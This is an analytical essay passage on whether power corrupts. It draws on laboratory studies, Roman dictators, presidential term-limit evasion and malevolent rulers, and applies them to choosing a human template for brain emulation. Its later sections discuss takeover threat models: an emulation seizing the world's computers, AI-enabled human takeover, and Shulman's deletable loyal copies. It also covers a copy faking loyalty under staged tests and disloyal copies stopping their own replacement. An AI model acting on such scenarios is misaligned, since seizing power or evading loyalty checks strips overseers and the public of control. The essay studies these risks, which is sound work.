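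The supervisors' opinions of the workers are more informative. Supervisors with powers rated the workers lower and were less likely to think they were self-motivated. 35% wanted to meet the worker for a coffee, compared with 79% of the other supervisors, but in groups this small that is a difference of about six people. Kipnis was also measuring contempt more than dishonesty, because his supervisors were allowed to use their powers.

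MacLellan could find no published replication of Kipnis's experiment, and none of the specialists he asked knew of one. So he ran a small pilot for a bachelor's thesis, expecting the same result. His supervisors used their powers in only one of 16 attempts, and their opinions of the workers did not noticeably differ from those of supervisors without powers. He suggested that open use of power had become less acceptable in management since 1972. The pilot included too few attempts to refute Kipnis, but Kipnis's experiment was also too small to rely on.

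### Leaders who divide money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues used real money in an adapted dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum and the others have no say. Following Sturm and Antonakis's review *Interpersonal Power* (2013), they defined power as having discretion and the means to impose one's will on others, so they could increase a leader's power by adding either options or followers.

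In their first study, the researchers randomly picked 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about the pay of one or three followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower would get 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50, which cost the follower 60. Some leaders could also take an extra 150, which cost the follower 180. With three followers, the selfish options caused the same total loss, split among the followers. The table shows the estimated probability that a leader chose a selfish option.

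| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

Giving leaders more followers raised misuse of power about as much as giving them another option did. Leaders with the most power were twice as likely to choose selfishly as those with the least. They earned $15.60 on average for about 15 minutes.

Some of those leaders may have seen nothing wrong in taking the money. So in a second study, Bendahan and colleagues asked everyone what a responsible leader should choose. Only about 3% picked the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone this result before the game. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. Ninety-six of the leaders had one follower and three options throughout. The other 72, chosen at random, gained two more followers in the second stage and a fourth option in the third. A hundred points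 were worth $2.

| Leader's choice | Leader gets | One follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Even split | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Selfish | 150 | 10 | 50 |
| Very selfish | 250 | not offered | 10 |

Among the leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. Among the others it stayed between 13% and 15%. Bendahan and colleagues also compared leaders' choices with what they had said beforehand a responsible leader would do. Of those who had said such a leader would not choose the selfish option, 81% of the leaders who gained power chose it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of those who did not. Many leaders therefore broke their own rule when they controlled only one stranger's pay, and extra power made this more common.

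Attraction cannot explain the difference, because nobody applied to be a leader. Bendahan and colleagues think power changed the leaders, and they express this as a formula for how much a leader values a choice *x*:

*U*(*x*) = *L* + *l* × *x* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

In this model, a leader receives starting pay plus a gain from each extra unit taken, and feels guilt for each unit beyond what the social norm allows. By assumption, the guilt per unit falls as the leader's power rises. A leader who has reached the norm will take more only if the gain per unit is greater than the guilt per unit. Being able to take more units does not by itself lead anyone to break the norm, because total guilt grows in step with the amount taken. If more leaders break the norm, the model therefore implies that their guilt per unit has fallen.

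But a leader might feel the same guilt for breaking the norm however much he takes. If that guilt outweighs any gain below $2, he will refuse the extra $1 in the first stage and take the extra $3 in the third, even though his conscience hasn't changed. The clearest rise in misuse came in the third stage, when the prize grew. In the second stage, the prize was still $1, and the rise was small and statistically weak. Misuse may also have seemed less cruel in that stage because each follower lost only 40 cents instead of $1.20. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a better experiment, in which a leader gains followers and options elsewhere while his dealings with the first follower stay exactly the same.

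### What honesty protected against

Weeks before the second study, the students filled in a personality questionnaire that included an honesty scale. On the day of the study, they played a two-player game that measured selfishness. Each player does better by betraying the other, but together they do best if neither does. Leaders who scored as honest made fewer selfish choices at the start, and leaders who had played the game selfishly made more selfish choices. But Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty weakened the effect of power.

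As an invented example, suppose an honest leader at first misuses one opportunity in ten and a dishonest leader misuses four. If power adds two in ten for both, they end at three and six. Choosing the honest leader is well worth doing because it halves the misuse, but that leader still misuses three times as many opportunities as at first. The real experiment, in which only 72 leaders gained power, was too small to show that honest and dishonest leaders deteriorate equally. Honesty may have given some protection that the researchers could not detect.

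Bendahan and colleagues did find that testosterone, measured in saliva taken in the morning before the game, made a difference. In their model, power raised misuse more than twice as much in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone, after allowing for sex. Mead and colleagues (2018) followed up by hypothesizing that power makes people with high testosterone more narcissistic, and that narcissism leads to corruption. Dolan (2018), in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*, reports that Mead and colleagues linked higher testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. A scanning project should not read much into this yet, because Bendahan and colleagues measured the hormone without altering it, their result rests on one group of students, and power also raised misuse among leaders with low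 testosterone. It is also unclear what a template's hormone level would mean for an emulation, since its engineers might leave hormones out or set them as they pleased.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about character. They studied moral identity, which is how central being moral is to a person's sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful went with more self-interest in people with a weak moral identity and less in those with a strong one. This fits the idea that power reveals character, as does an experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, described by MacLellan, in which students divided work between themselves and absent partners. Students who thought of relationships as exchanges left more work to the others, while those who felt responsible for other people took on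 more themselves. Liljenquist and her colleagues likewise found that powerful negotiators relied more on their own attitudes to sharing and paid less attention to their opponent's reputation.

If DeCelles and colleagues are right, giving power to a template with a strong moral identity might make that person better, though a strong moral identity would be easy to fake. The results of Bendahan and colleagues suggest that the person would start out good but get worse. The two teams measured different traits, so both could be right. But the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues is closer to the position an emulation would be in, because it gave leaders control of other people's money and recorded what they took, while DeCelles and colleagues studied the experience of power.

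### Feeling powerful and having power

Many experiments on power use priming, in which people recall or imagine having power before they do some task. In one, primed people were more likely to draw a letter E on their foreheads so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. Priming is inexpensive, but remembering power is not the same as having it, and participants may guess what the experimenter expects. Bendahan and colleagues criticised earlier work on both grounds, and added that its stakes were usually low or imaginary. Foulk's *Being the boss is not always good* describes a field experiment with 108 managers, but even in a workplace, making people feel more powerful does not give them any new authority.

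Fraud has damaged this literature too. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who fabricated data, worked on the subject. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a reading list, advises checking or blacklisting any paper connected with him. It flags a 2010 paper reporting that powerful people condemn other people's cheating more while holding themselves to a lower standard. Joris Lammers, the paper's lead author, says an investigating committee cleared it.

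Experiments that grant real control are fewer but have held up better. *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) describes a paid experiment that, like the earlier study, varied the number of followers and options leaders had. Leaders with more discretion again acted more in their own interest, which supports the earlier result but does not exactly replicate it. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral problems in a less principled way, which is some evidence that power affects how people think as well as what they can get away with. But real control does not guarantee a reliable result. Kipnis also gave his supervisors control over someone's work, and MacLellan's pilot did not reproduce his findings.

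A lack of power can also lead to dishonesty. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* links lower power to more lies told for self-promotion. An applicant facing a selection board has little power, as does a copy whose owner can delete it, so tests would show how candidates behave when they have very little power. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and ties antisocial tendencies only to power over others. If that is right, an owner could let an emulation run its own affairs without much risk, as long as it had no power over others.

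### Yudkowsky's sincere revolutionary

In *Why Does Power Corrupt?* (October 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human rationality, offers an evolutionary explanation of why power changes people. He imagines an ambitious young man in a prehistoric tribe. If the young man openly asked for power to take more wives and meat, nobody would support him. He could lie about his reasons, but people are fairly good at spotting liars. He would do best if he sincerely believed that the chief was corrupt and that he himself would rule for everyone's good, and then, once in charge, came to feel that he deserved the wives and meat. Men like that would have left more children, so people today may have inherited both the sincerity and the later change.

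Power can corrupt people who have no secret plan to abuse it. In *Evolutionary Psychology* (2007), Yudkowsky distinguishes a behaviour's evolutionary cause, which is the reproductive success of ancestors, from its cause in the brain. Stalin may have thought himself an altruist, but Yudkowsky argues that some circuit in his brain must have registered gains and losses of power and made power feel good, or power could not have corrupted him. A faithful emulation would include that circuit. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI written from scratch would have no reason to develop it, any more than it would start to bleed. This is a problem for the emulation-first path, which relies on inherited human motives.

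He concludes that feeling it would be right to seize power is weak evidence that it would be, so he recommends a rule against cheating to seize power even for the good of the tribe. His argument implies that sincerity is almost no reason to choose someone as a template, because a candidate who would later abuse power could mean every word in an interview and pass even a perfect lie detector.

The Swiss results fit the first half of this story. Before they knew who would lead, nearly all the leaders said that a responsible leader would leave the follower a fair share, and most then broke that rule. But they had little reason to deceive anyone when they answered, and the results don't show whether they still thought it was wrong to take more. Some may have changed their minds about what they deserved, as Yudkowsky would predict, while others may have known they were behaving badly and wanted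 the money. The finding about less principled moral reasoning suggests that some leaders did change their minds.

Yudkowsky's theory has more difficulty explaining the differences between people. If evolution gave everyone the same response to power, the change should be nearly universal, yet 19% of the leaders who gained power never broke their own rule in the last two stages. DeCelles and colleagues found that some people became less selfish when they felt powerful. Yudkowsky can accommodate this because he thinks people can resist the temptation, but his theory predicts less with each exception he allows. He also concedes that he would have to change his explanation for hunter-gatherer bands, which tend to be fairly egalitarian and may have had no powerful chief to replace. None of these experiments tests where the tendency came from. People might learn over a lifetime that taking things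 is pleasant when nobody can object.

### From $1 a round to power without end

Leaders in the second Swiss study earned $59 on average and at most $99. They took money from people they could not identify, and their power ended with the experiment, after 15 decisions. An emulation in control of the world's computers could have power over billions of people, with no deadline for giving it up.

In one respect the experiments are closer to holding great power than employers' integrity tests are, because the students faced no punishment and only conscience held them back. The researchers chose the leaders at random, and misuse rose both when they added followers and when they added options. They suggest that the causes are bigger temptations and weaker guilt, which have no obvious reason to disappear as the stakes grow. So it is reasonable to expect that more power would also lead to more misuse,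 on average, among people with great power.

The results are compatible with almost any rate of misuse among people with absolute power. Misuse doubled in the first study, from 39% to 78%, but it cannot double again, so that increase can't simply be extrapolated. Nearly everyone might abuse absolute power, because the rewards are so large and guilt keeps fading. Or far fewer than 78% might, because many people who would take 40 cents from a stranger would never imprison one. Greater power increases both the temptation and the harm, and no experiment has measured which would influence people more. Ethics committees would not allow an experiment that gave students the chance to ruin somebody's life.

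The experiment also doesn't show how leaders would behave if their power stayed the same for years. Over 15 decisions, leaders who gained power behaved steadily worse, but the researchers kept giving them more of it. If their power had stayed the same, they might have grown used to it and stopped, or found excuses for taking more.

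## Rulers with few limits: the Roman dictatorship and modern presidents

Laboratory experiments can't offer prizes as large as the power to rule a country, so evidence about such prizes has to come from people who have ruled, and their record is mixed. For about three centuries, Roman dictators held enormous power for short periods and almost always gave it up. Among modern presidents who reach the date when the constitution requires them to leave office, about a third try to stay.

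### A dictator for one task

Roman citizens elected two consuls each year to govern the Republic. If the consuls could not handle a crisis themselves, one of them could name a dictator, who outranked every other official until he had dealt with it. In *Timeline of the Roman Dictatorship*, a companion to his 2021 history of the office, the historian Mark Wilson counts at least 85 uses over three centuries.

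The senate or the people might press for a dictator, but a consul named him, alone and at night, according to *Dictator* (2022), a review of Wilson's book in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review. *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator. The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship* (Díaz Fernández, 2023), another review, adds that the consul looked for the man best able to meet the need, rather than the one with the most distinguished name or highest rank.

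The earliest dictators mostly faced wars that threatened the city. Later ones also took over a campaign while the consuls were busy, settled civil unrest, ran elections or performed a religious ceremony. From 363 BC, some had only one narrow job. A dictator could command troops and also act inside the city. In civil conflicts, he typically crushed the leaders and spared their followers. But his authority over other officials covered only his task. If the Romans wanted more from him, such as holding elections after he won a war, they extended the task or gave him a second one.

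Wilson argues that custom required a Roman dictator to resign as soon as he had finished the job, however long it took. Textbooks usually say that a dictator served for at most six months. The Roman historian Livy and the Greek historian Dionysius both report this limit for the first dictators, but Wilson doubts that it lasted. Some dictators stayed longer, and he argues that Sulla, who revived the office in the first century BC, would not have risked invalidating everything he did by breaking a real rule.

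In the 66 cases that the Bryn Mawr review of *Dictator* counts, only one Roman dictator tried to stay beyond the limits of his task. With so few cases, the true rate of overstaying could still be as high as 7%, but the sources are a bigger worry. Most were written long after the events, and Sulla and Caesar influenced how their authors saw the office. A writer who knew how Caesar had ended up might have made the early dictators look more dutiful than they were.

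### Why dictators resigned

Díaz Fernández reports that Wilson attributes these resignations only to custom and trust, and finds no law that required them. The senate and people trusted the consul to choose a good dictator, and everyone trusted the dictator to solve the problem and leave office. This trust held for generations, even though Roman politicians competed fiercely.

Wilson's explanation is that a dictator stood alone. Until the first century BC he could not count on an army that was loyal to him personally, though the Bryn Mawr review of *Dictator* calls this debatable. His soldiers were citizens who expected to go home after the campaign. To keep his post, he would have had to persuade them to back him against the consuls, the senate and their own neighbours.

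A dictator also lost little by resigning. He returned to life among the other leading men of Rome, with credit for whatever he had achieved and a good chance of holding office again. If he refused to resign, he would gain some extra months of command but make enemies of the people whose respect he had spent his career trying to win.

Different consuls chose these men over three centuries and for very different jobs, so the consuls are unlikely to have judged character well every time. The dictators' circumstances probably explain most of their good conduct. The method of selection may have helped too, because a man could not become dictator just by putting himself forward. For a scanning project, the Roman record therefore supports narrow tasks and appointment by others more than it supports choosing any particular kind of person.

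### Sulla and Caesar

After the war with Hannibal ended in 201 BC, the Romans stopped appointing dictators. They had more commanders available, and the senators preferred to share out important jobs among themselves. Sulla brought the office back in 82 BC, after using his own army to win a civil war. He got the post by election rather than by a consul's nomination, and his task of putting the state in order had no obvious end.

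Wilson thinks Sulla was closer to the old model of a dictator than his reputation suggests. Sulla is notorious for the proscriptions, lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, but according to Wilson he carried these out mainly as a general, before he became dictator. As dictator he mostly reformed institutions, and he resigned when he thought he had finished. His resignation suggests that cruel people sometimes give up power. But he had served one faction, and nobody else had the authority to decide when he should leave.

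Caesar used a series of dictatorships to govern the empire. He took the last *in perpetuo*, usually translated as "for life". Wilson points out that the Latin can also mean "without interruption", and thinks Caesar might eventually have resigned to pass his powers to an heir. Even so, choosing a successor is very different from handing power back. A group of senators murdered Caesar in 44 BC, and his ally Antony then abolished the dictatorship. When the Romans offered it to Caesar's heir Augustus in 22 BC, he turned it down because by then he had other ways to rule.

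Sulla and Caesar may have been more ambitious than the earlier dictators, but unlike them, each also commanded soldiers who had followed him for years and would fight other Romans for him. With that support, he no longer needed the senate's trust and could ignore the custom of stepping down.

### Presidents at the end of their terms

Modern term limits are written law, and it is easy to tell when a president has broken one. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) examined 234 terms that expired in 106 countries between 2000 and August 2018. For each country, they used news reports and earlier research to find out whether the president had tried to get round the limit. They counted only concrete steps as attempts, not jokes or hints.

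They found 60 attempts, six of which would have benefited a past or future president instead of the current one. About a third of the presidents who reached their term limit tried to stay in office, and none of them simply ignored the constitution. The share was about half when excluding the world's strongest democracies.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
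| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Get judges to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Rwanda had made its presidential term limit especially hard to change, requiring three-quarters of both chambers of parliament and a referendum. In 2015, 3.6 million of about six million voters signed petitions to allow President Paul Kagame another term. Parliament agreed, and 98.9% of those who voted in the referendum approved. When Kagame accepted, he said, "I don't think that what we need is an eternal leader." The new rules limit future presidents to ten years, but Kagame could stay in office until 2034.

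Other presidents removed their limits in stages. The 1997 peace agreement that ended Tajikistan's civil war limited the president to one seven-year term. In 2003 President Emomali Rahmon won a referendum that allowed him two more, and in 2016 another referendum abolished the limit. Uganda dropped its term limit in 2005. In 2017 President Yoweri Museveni, who was about to become too old to run again, had the age limit removed as well.

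Elections had not filtered out these leaders, since in 46 of the 60 attempts the leader had first come to power by winning a democratic election. Term limits also worked worst against the strongest presidents. All 16 proposed amendments to abolish term limits passed, while 11 of the 15 to allow one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because only very powerful presidents dared to seek abolition.

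### What stopped the others

Of the 20 failed attempts, 15 were amendments. Public resistance defeated 12 of those, the president's own party defeated two, and a court defeated one. In Burkina Faso, Blaise Compaoré had been in power for 27 years when he tried to extend his rule again in 2014. He seemed to have the votes in parliament, but some of his allies had already defected, and tens of thousands of people protested. Protesters burned down the parliament building, and the army forced him to resign. In Paraguay in 2017, protesters set fire to part of the Congress building after the Senate approved a change that would have let President Horacio Cartes run again. Cartes then announced in a letter to the archbishop that he was giving up the attempt.

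Presidents like these may have misjudged their own popularity. People under a repressive government often hide what they think of it, so a small protest can grow much faster than the ruler expects. The same habit would make it hard for an emulation's owners to learn what its subordinates thought of it.

Judges were much less helpful. They helped the president in about 30% of the successful cases. The exception was Colombia, where in 2010 the constitutional court blocked a referendum on a third term for Álvaro Uribe. Some reports put his approval rating at 90%, but he obeyed the court and left. When Niger's constitutional court tried to block a referendum in 2009, President Mamadou Tandja dismissed the judges, appointed new ones and won the vote. Soldiers overthrew him the following February.

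A ruling party can restrain its leader even where elections are unfair. Eleven presidents from the same party won Mexico's elections between 1938 and 2000, and none could run for a second term, so ambitious politicians had a reason to stay loyal and wait their turn. In a regime built around one man, his rivals have no such prospect, and Versteeg and colleagues cite research suggesting they are more likely to plot a coup. A term limit can make a dictatorship more stable, because the people next in line will defend it.

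Presidents may also obey a limit more readily if it lets them return to office later. In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) argue that a president will step down more willingly for one term than permanently, and that the break gives the opposition time to recover. They doubt that the American limit, which permanently bars a president after two terms, is the best model. The Roman dictators fit this argument, since their careers could continue after they left the post.

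Xi Jinping falls outside the study because of its cut-off date. China's legislature removed his term limit in March 2018, by 2,958 votes to two, and he began a third term as president in 2023. Mauritania's president, Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, stepped aside, although members of his party had petitioned for an amendment that would have kept him in office. In the United States, *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) discusses possible loopholes in the two-term limit, after Donald Trump suggested he was open to a third term and his company sold "Trump 2028" merchandise. Neither the suggestion nor the merchandise would count as an attempt by Versteeg and colleagues' standard.

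Every president who failed had needed the cooperation of legislators, party colleagues or soldiers, and enough of them refused. A ruler who could fill those posts with copies of one loyal person would be much harder to stop. Term lengths would also need rethinking if the ruler's mind ran faster than the voters' minds.

### The people missing from the record

A president who leaves on time may have wanted to stay. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had, but he took no steps because he knew he would fail, so the study counts him as not having tried. If every president wanted to stay and only a third thought they could, the figures would look much the same as if only a third had wanted to. The study therefore measures ambition and opportunity together, and an emulation with great power would have plenty of opportunity.

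Rulers are also an unusual group. If 2% of people were ruthless, and ruthless people were ten times as likely as others to reach the top, they would make up about 17% of rulers. These figures are invented, but they show how a history of rulers could make power look more dangerous than it would be in the hands of an ordinary person. A project might reasonably look for its template among people who never wanted power, but they are almost entirely absent from that history, so nobody knows how they would have ruled.

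The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Most rulers had to keep supporters happy and worry about assassins, and some behaved well for that reason. Rulers might have behaved much worse if they had been as secure as an emulation that controlled its own computers.

### Malevolent rulers

Some writers would start by keeping the worst people out of power. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that many of the worst tyrants scored very high on at least some of four "dark" traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (a callous lack of empathy and guilt) and sadism (enjoying other people's suffering). Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture and turned on old friends. Hitler had the men who tried to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and repeatedly watched a film of their deaths.

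Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people may be overrepresented among leaders, because they want power more than others do and may be better at getting it. The most dangerous are those with enough self-control to hide what they are like. Psychologists mostly study psychopaths who have been caught and imprisoned. Experienced politicians have also misjudged tyrants they met. Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and Churchill, who said this was a mistake, trusted Stalin, saying "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin."

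They therefore want tests that a clever candidate cannot cheat, which rules out questionnaires and interviews. Former colleagues could describe the candidate, but he may have charmed or bribed them. Some existing tests judge personality from how people perform a task, without telling them which trait is being measured, but these seem to have low validity. The most ambitious idea is to scan someone's brain while he watches people or animals in pain, and look for signs of pleasure or a lack of distress.

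Such a scan would need a lot of development. Researchers would have to train it on people already known to be malevolent, most of whom would be diagnosed psychopaths rather than those careful enough to avoid diagnosis. Brain-imaging studies are also often too small to give reliable results. If the test did work, Althaus and Baumann would use it on candidates for high office and on the first people chosen for emulation. They add that competition might bring malevolence back even if none of the first emulations were malevolent.

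Althaus and Baumann raise several objections to their own proposal. A government could use the test to brand its opponents as psychopaths. Judging people by their brains rather than their actions may be unfair, and any test will make mistakes. Hindsight is also a problem, because biographers look harder for cruelty in a leader who killed millions than in one who governed well. Political instability and extreme ideologies may explain more of the harm than personality does. Althaus and Baumann concede that ideology has probably mattered more in history, but they reply that malevolent people are drawn to violent ideologies, and that Khrushchev and Gorbachev did far less harm than Stalin while broadly sharing his beliefs.

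That comparison is suggestive, but the three men also ruled in very different times. The case for keeping sadists away from power hardly depends on it, since few people would want a sadist as a template even if personality explained only a small part of what tyrants did. The test could not identify someone who starts out decent and changes in office, as the Swiss experiments suggest some people do. Someone would also need the authority to impose it. Nobody could have made Stalin take a test once he ran the Soviet Union, but a scanning project could test every candidate before the scan.

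In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours rates the problem as "sometimes recommended" for people choosing a career, and says it knows of fewer good opportunities in this area than in its top priorities.

### After a takeover

*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), by Tom Davidson of Forethought, compares an AI that seizes the world for itself with a person who uses AI to seize it. Such a person would have more power than any tyrant has had. Davidson argues that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that someone who takes over is unlikely to be typical. The January version called such people "likely dark triad", meaning likely to be narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic. The May revision says only that they are more likely than other people to have these traits.

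Davidson also thinks that whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on their respect for the law and for other people's freedom. If so, a project that chose the candidate with the noblest plans for the world could easily choose badly, because an idealist without that respect would have a strong motive to take over.

Davidson offers some hope by arguing that selfish people often harm others to get ahead, and that a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less reason to. Stalin's record counts against this, since he launched the Great Terror years after defeating his main rivals, although he may never have felt safe. Davidson acknowledges that the argument doesn't apply to rulers who want revenge or enjoy cruelty.

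Readers debated this point on LessWrong in response to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One commenter argued that conquerors have sometimes been kind for practical reasons. Even Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed their help, but a ruler who could replace everyone with machines would not need anyone's help. Another replied that once people have food and shelter, most of what they want involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared, so a ruler would at least want humanity to survive. The first commenter answered that a ruler who wants others to cower is not reassuring, and that AI companions might suit him just as well.

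Neither commenter could point to a real example, because no human has ever had that much power. The first commenter's claim about practical reasons fits the record of dictators and presidents, who mostly left office when they depended on people who wanted them gone. The second may be right that rulers want subjects, but they could still treat those subjects terribly.

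## Shulman's groups of loyal copies, and Hanson's reply

Some presidents who tried to outstay their terms failed because other people refused to help them. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes how emulation could produce an organisation in which hardly anyone would refuse. He calls it a superorganism, meaning a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's aims. He argues that such groups would outwork other emulations, that tests could establish their loyalties, and that competition would cause the groups to spread.

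### Why accepting deletion raises output

People work much better at some times than at others, because they get tired, bored or distracted, and they have to sleep. An emulation's owner could save its state regularly, find the saved state that worked best, and start a copy from it for each short task. When the copy finished, the owner would delete it and run the next copy on the same computer. For a longer job, one copy would first read the background material. The owner would then save that copy's state and start new copies from it, which would already know the material.

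Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an emulated accountant works eight hours a day at 60% of her best speed and sleeps or relaxes the rest of the time. She does the equivalent of 4.8 hours of her best work a day. A series of one-hour copies, each started at her best, would do 24 hours of such work on the same computer, five times as much. But the owner would delete 24 copies a day, and an accountant who objected would look for a way to escape.

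Shulman expects larger gains from experiments. An owner could teach a subject to thousands of copies in different ways, start the next round from whichever copy learned best, and delete the rest. The owner could test altered versions of the brain model the same way. Some discoveries would work only on copies of the same template, so a family that started experimenting early could keep extending its lead.

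### Testing a saved state and resetting the copies

All copies made from the same saved state start with the same motives. An owner could therefore test one state exhaustively, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software, and then fill any number of posts with copies of it. Shulman does not discuss whether a selfish copy could act loyal because it suspects that a temptation is staged.

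Experience might change a copy's values after the tests, so Shulman proposes that members of the group agree to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by fresh copies of the tested state. Suppose an owner has a million posts to fill, and each copy has a 1% chance per year of turning against the owner. If the copies stay in their posts, about 96,000 of them will be disloyal after ten years. If the owner replaces every copy daily, about 10,000 a year will still turn, but each will be deleted within a day, so only about 14 will be disloyal at any moment. If values change gradually over months, daily replacement should prevent almost all of the change.

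Replacing the copies doesn't fix weaknesses already in the saved state. A bribe that would tempt one fresh copy would probably tempt the next one too. An attacker could try a different trick on the same guard every morning, and the guard would remember none of the earlier attempts. The owner could give each new guard written notes, but the attacker could forge them. A copy that became disloyal would also have a strong reason to spend its one day stopping the replacements.

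### Competition, war and government

In Hanson's emulation economy, copying pushes wages down towards the cost of computing. Shulman points out that a family of emulations with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that refused deletion could not pay for the computers they needed. A superorganism could also protect its improvements without going to court, because its members would not make unauthorised copies of themselves.

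A government could ban such groups, but it might fall behind a country that allowed them. Shulman thinks emulation economies might double every few weeks. If two countries' economies started out the same size, and one doubled every three weeks while the other doubled every four, the first would be 20 times as large as the second after a year.

Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. For people who care about their own survival, that means a nine in ten chance of death. For a superorganism, losing 90% of its members would be no worse than its everyday deletions, because it could restart them as it built new computers. If it could double its numbers every three weeks, it would recover in about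 ten weeks.

The example leaves out that the attacker would need enough surviving factories to rebuild and would have to be sure that its first strike would work. But Shulman is right that deterrence usually depends on people's fear of dying. To deter a superorganism, a rival would have to threaten its saved states or its goals.

An owner could use the same techniques to staff a government, copying one tested emulation state billions of times to fill an army, a civil service and a police force, perhaps with one officer for each resident. Shulman says such a force could ban dangerous weapons, limit copying, enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". It could also help rival countries trust each other by supplying joint inspection teams. He thinks superorganisms would make it easier for a single authority to take control of the world. That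 would raise the risk of permanent rule by people with terrible values, but lower the risk that endless competition would eliminate happiness and humour. He therefore suggests selecting, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations carefully, before competition shapes them.

Tyranny looks like the easier of the two outcomes to reach, because a tyrant needs only officers who obey him. A liberal constitution depends on officers who will refuse an unlawful order, even from whoever holds their saved state, and who can adapt when the public changes its mind. Judges restarted every week from a state saved in 1950, for example, would bring the moral assumptions of 1950 to every case.

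### Who would accept deletion

Shulman thinks several kinds of belief could make people willing to accept deletion, and that some people already hold them. One comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called Relation R, rather than identity. Connectedness means direct psychological links, such as remembering yesterday's lunch. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness, which can link a woman of eighty to a childhood she has mostly forgotten.

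Suppose a copy starts work at nine from a state saved the night before, and its owner deletes it at noon. A fresh copy of the same state lacks only the morning's memories. Someone who cares mainly about psychological similarity might see the deletion as no worse than forgetting a morning. But if the copy had worked for ten years, deletion would destroy ten years of friendships and plans, and a fresh copy would be a much poorer substitute. A superorganism that relied on this view would have to keep its members' lives short, even if their values never drifted.

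Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. About 36% thought the traveller would survive, and 31% thought the traveller would die. When the organisers repeated the survey in 2020, 36% of philosophers in comparable departments chose survival and 34% chose death. They also asked a wider group of philosophers about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of those who answered, about 27% thought the person would survive, and 54% thought the person would die.

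A scanning project could find enough candidates among that 27%, but agreeing with a view in a survey is much easier than dying for it. Shulman also notes that the teletransporter case involves a single successor. Someone might expect to survive as that successor but not believe that another copy running at the same time is also them.

Other people might accept deletion for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take over her projects and commitments. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might approve of replacing one emulation with another that would do more good. For anyone choosing a template, the reason for accepting deletion matters as much as the willingness, because a follower of Parfit and a fanatic might both agree to it, but the fanatic would also be committed to a cause.

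Copies might also change their minds about being deleted. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes discuss what rights copies should have. Hughes mentions David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, in which people send out clones that last only 48 hours but still agonise over whether they are separate people with a right to life. A novel is not evidence, but the worry is reasonable, because a template who agrees to the arrangement before the scan is not about to be deleted.

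### Hanson's objections

In the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that shared values are less useful and harder to achieve than Shulman assumes. Evolution and business both produce close unity on a small scale, within a brain or a work team, but much less within a species or a nation. If unity were valuable and easy to achieve, it would probably be more common at larger scales. Hanson also suspects that making people more loyal would make them less mentally agile, since evolution has already adapted humans to loyal teams.

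He adds that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Two copies who want to put out a fire might both run for the hose, leaving nobody to call the fire brigade. Experiments with identical twins suggest that similarity can help or hinder coordination. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared how often pairs of children aged 7 to 13 agreed on answers without negotiating. The 53 pairs of identical twins agreed more than the 85 pairs of fraternal twins or the 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age. *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity* reported mixed results from a marble game. When twins aged 7 to 9 had to take turns winning marbles, fraternal twins competed more than identical ones. But when success always rewarded both children, identical twins competed much more, because they fought over who would use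 which end of the apparatus.

Copies might therefore be good at giving the same answer but bad at taking different roles. That seems a fairly small obstacle for adults, who could draw up a rota or toss a coin. Hanson's examples from nature and business are also less relevant to new copies, because members of a species or a nation differ from the start. Copying a file reproduces its values with almost no effort, and keeping those values the same takes effort only once the copies learn different things.

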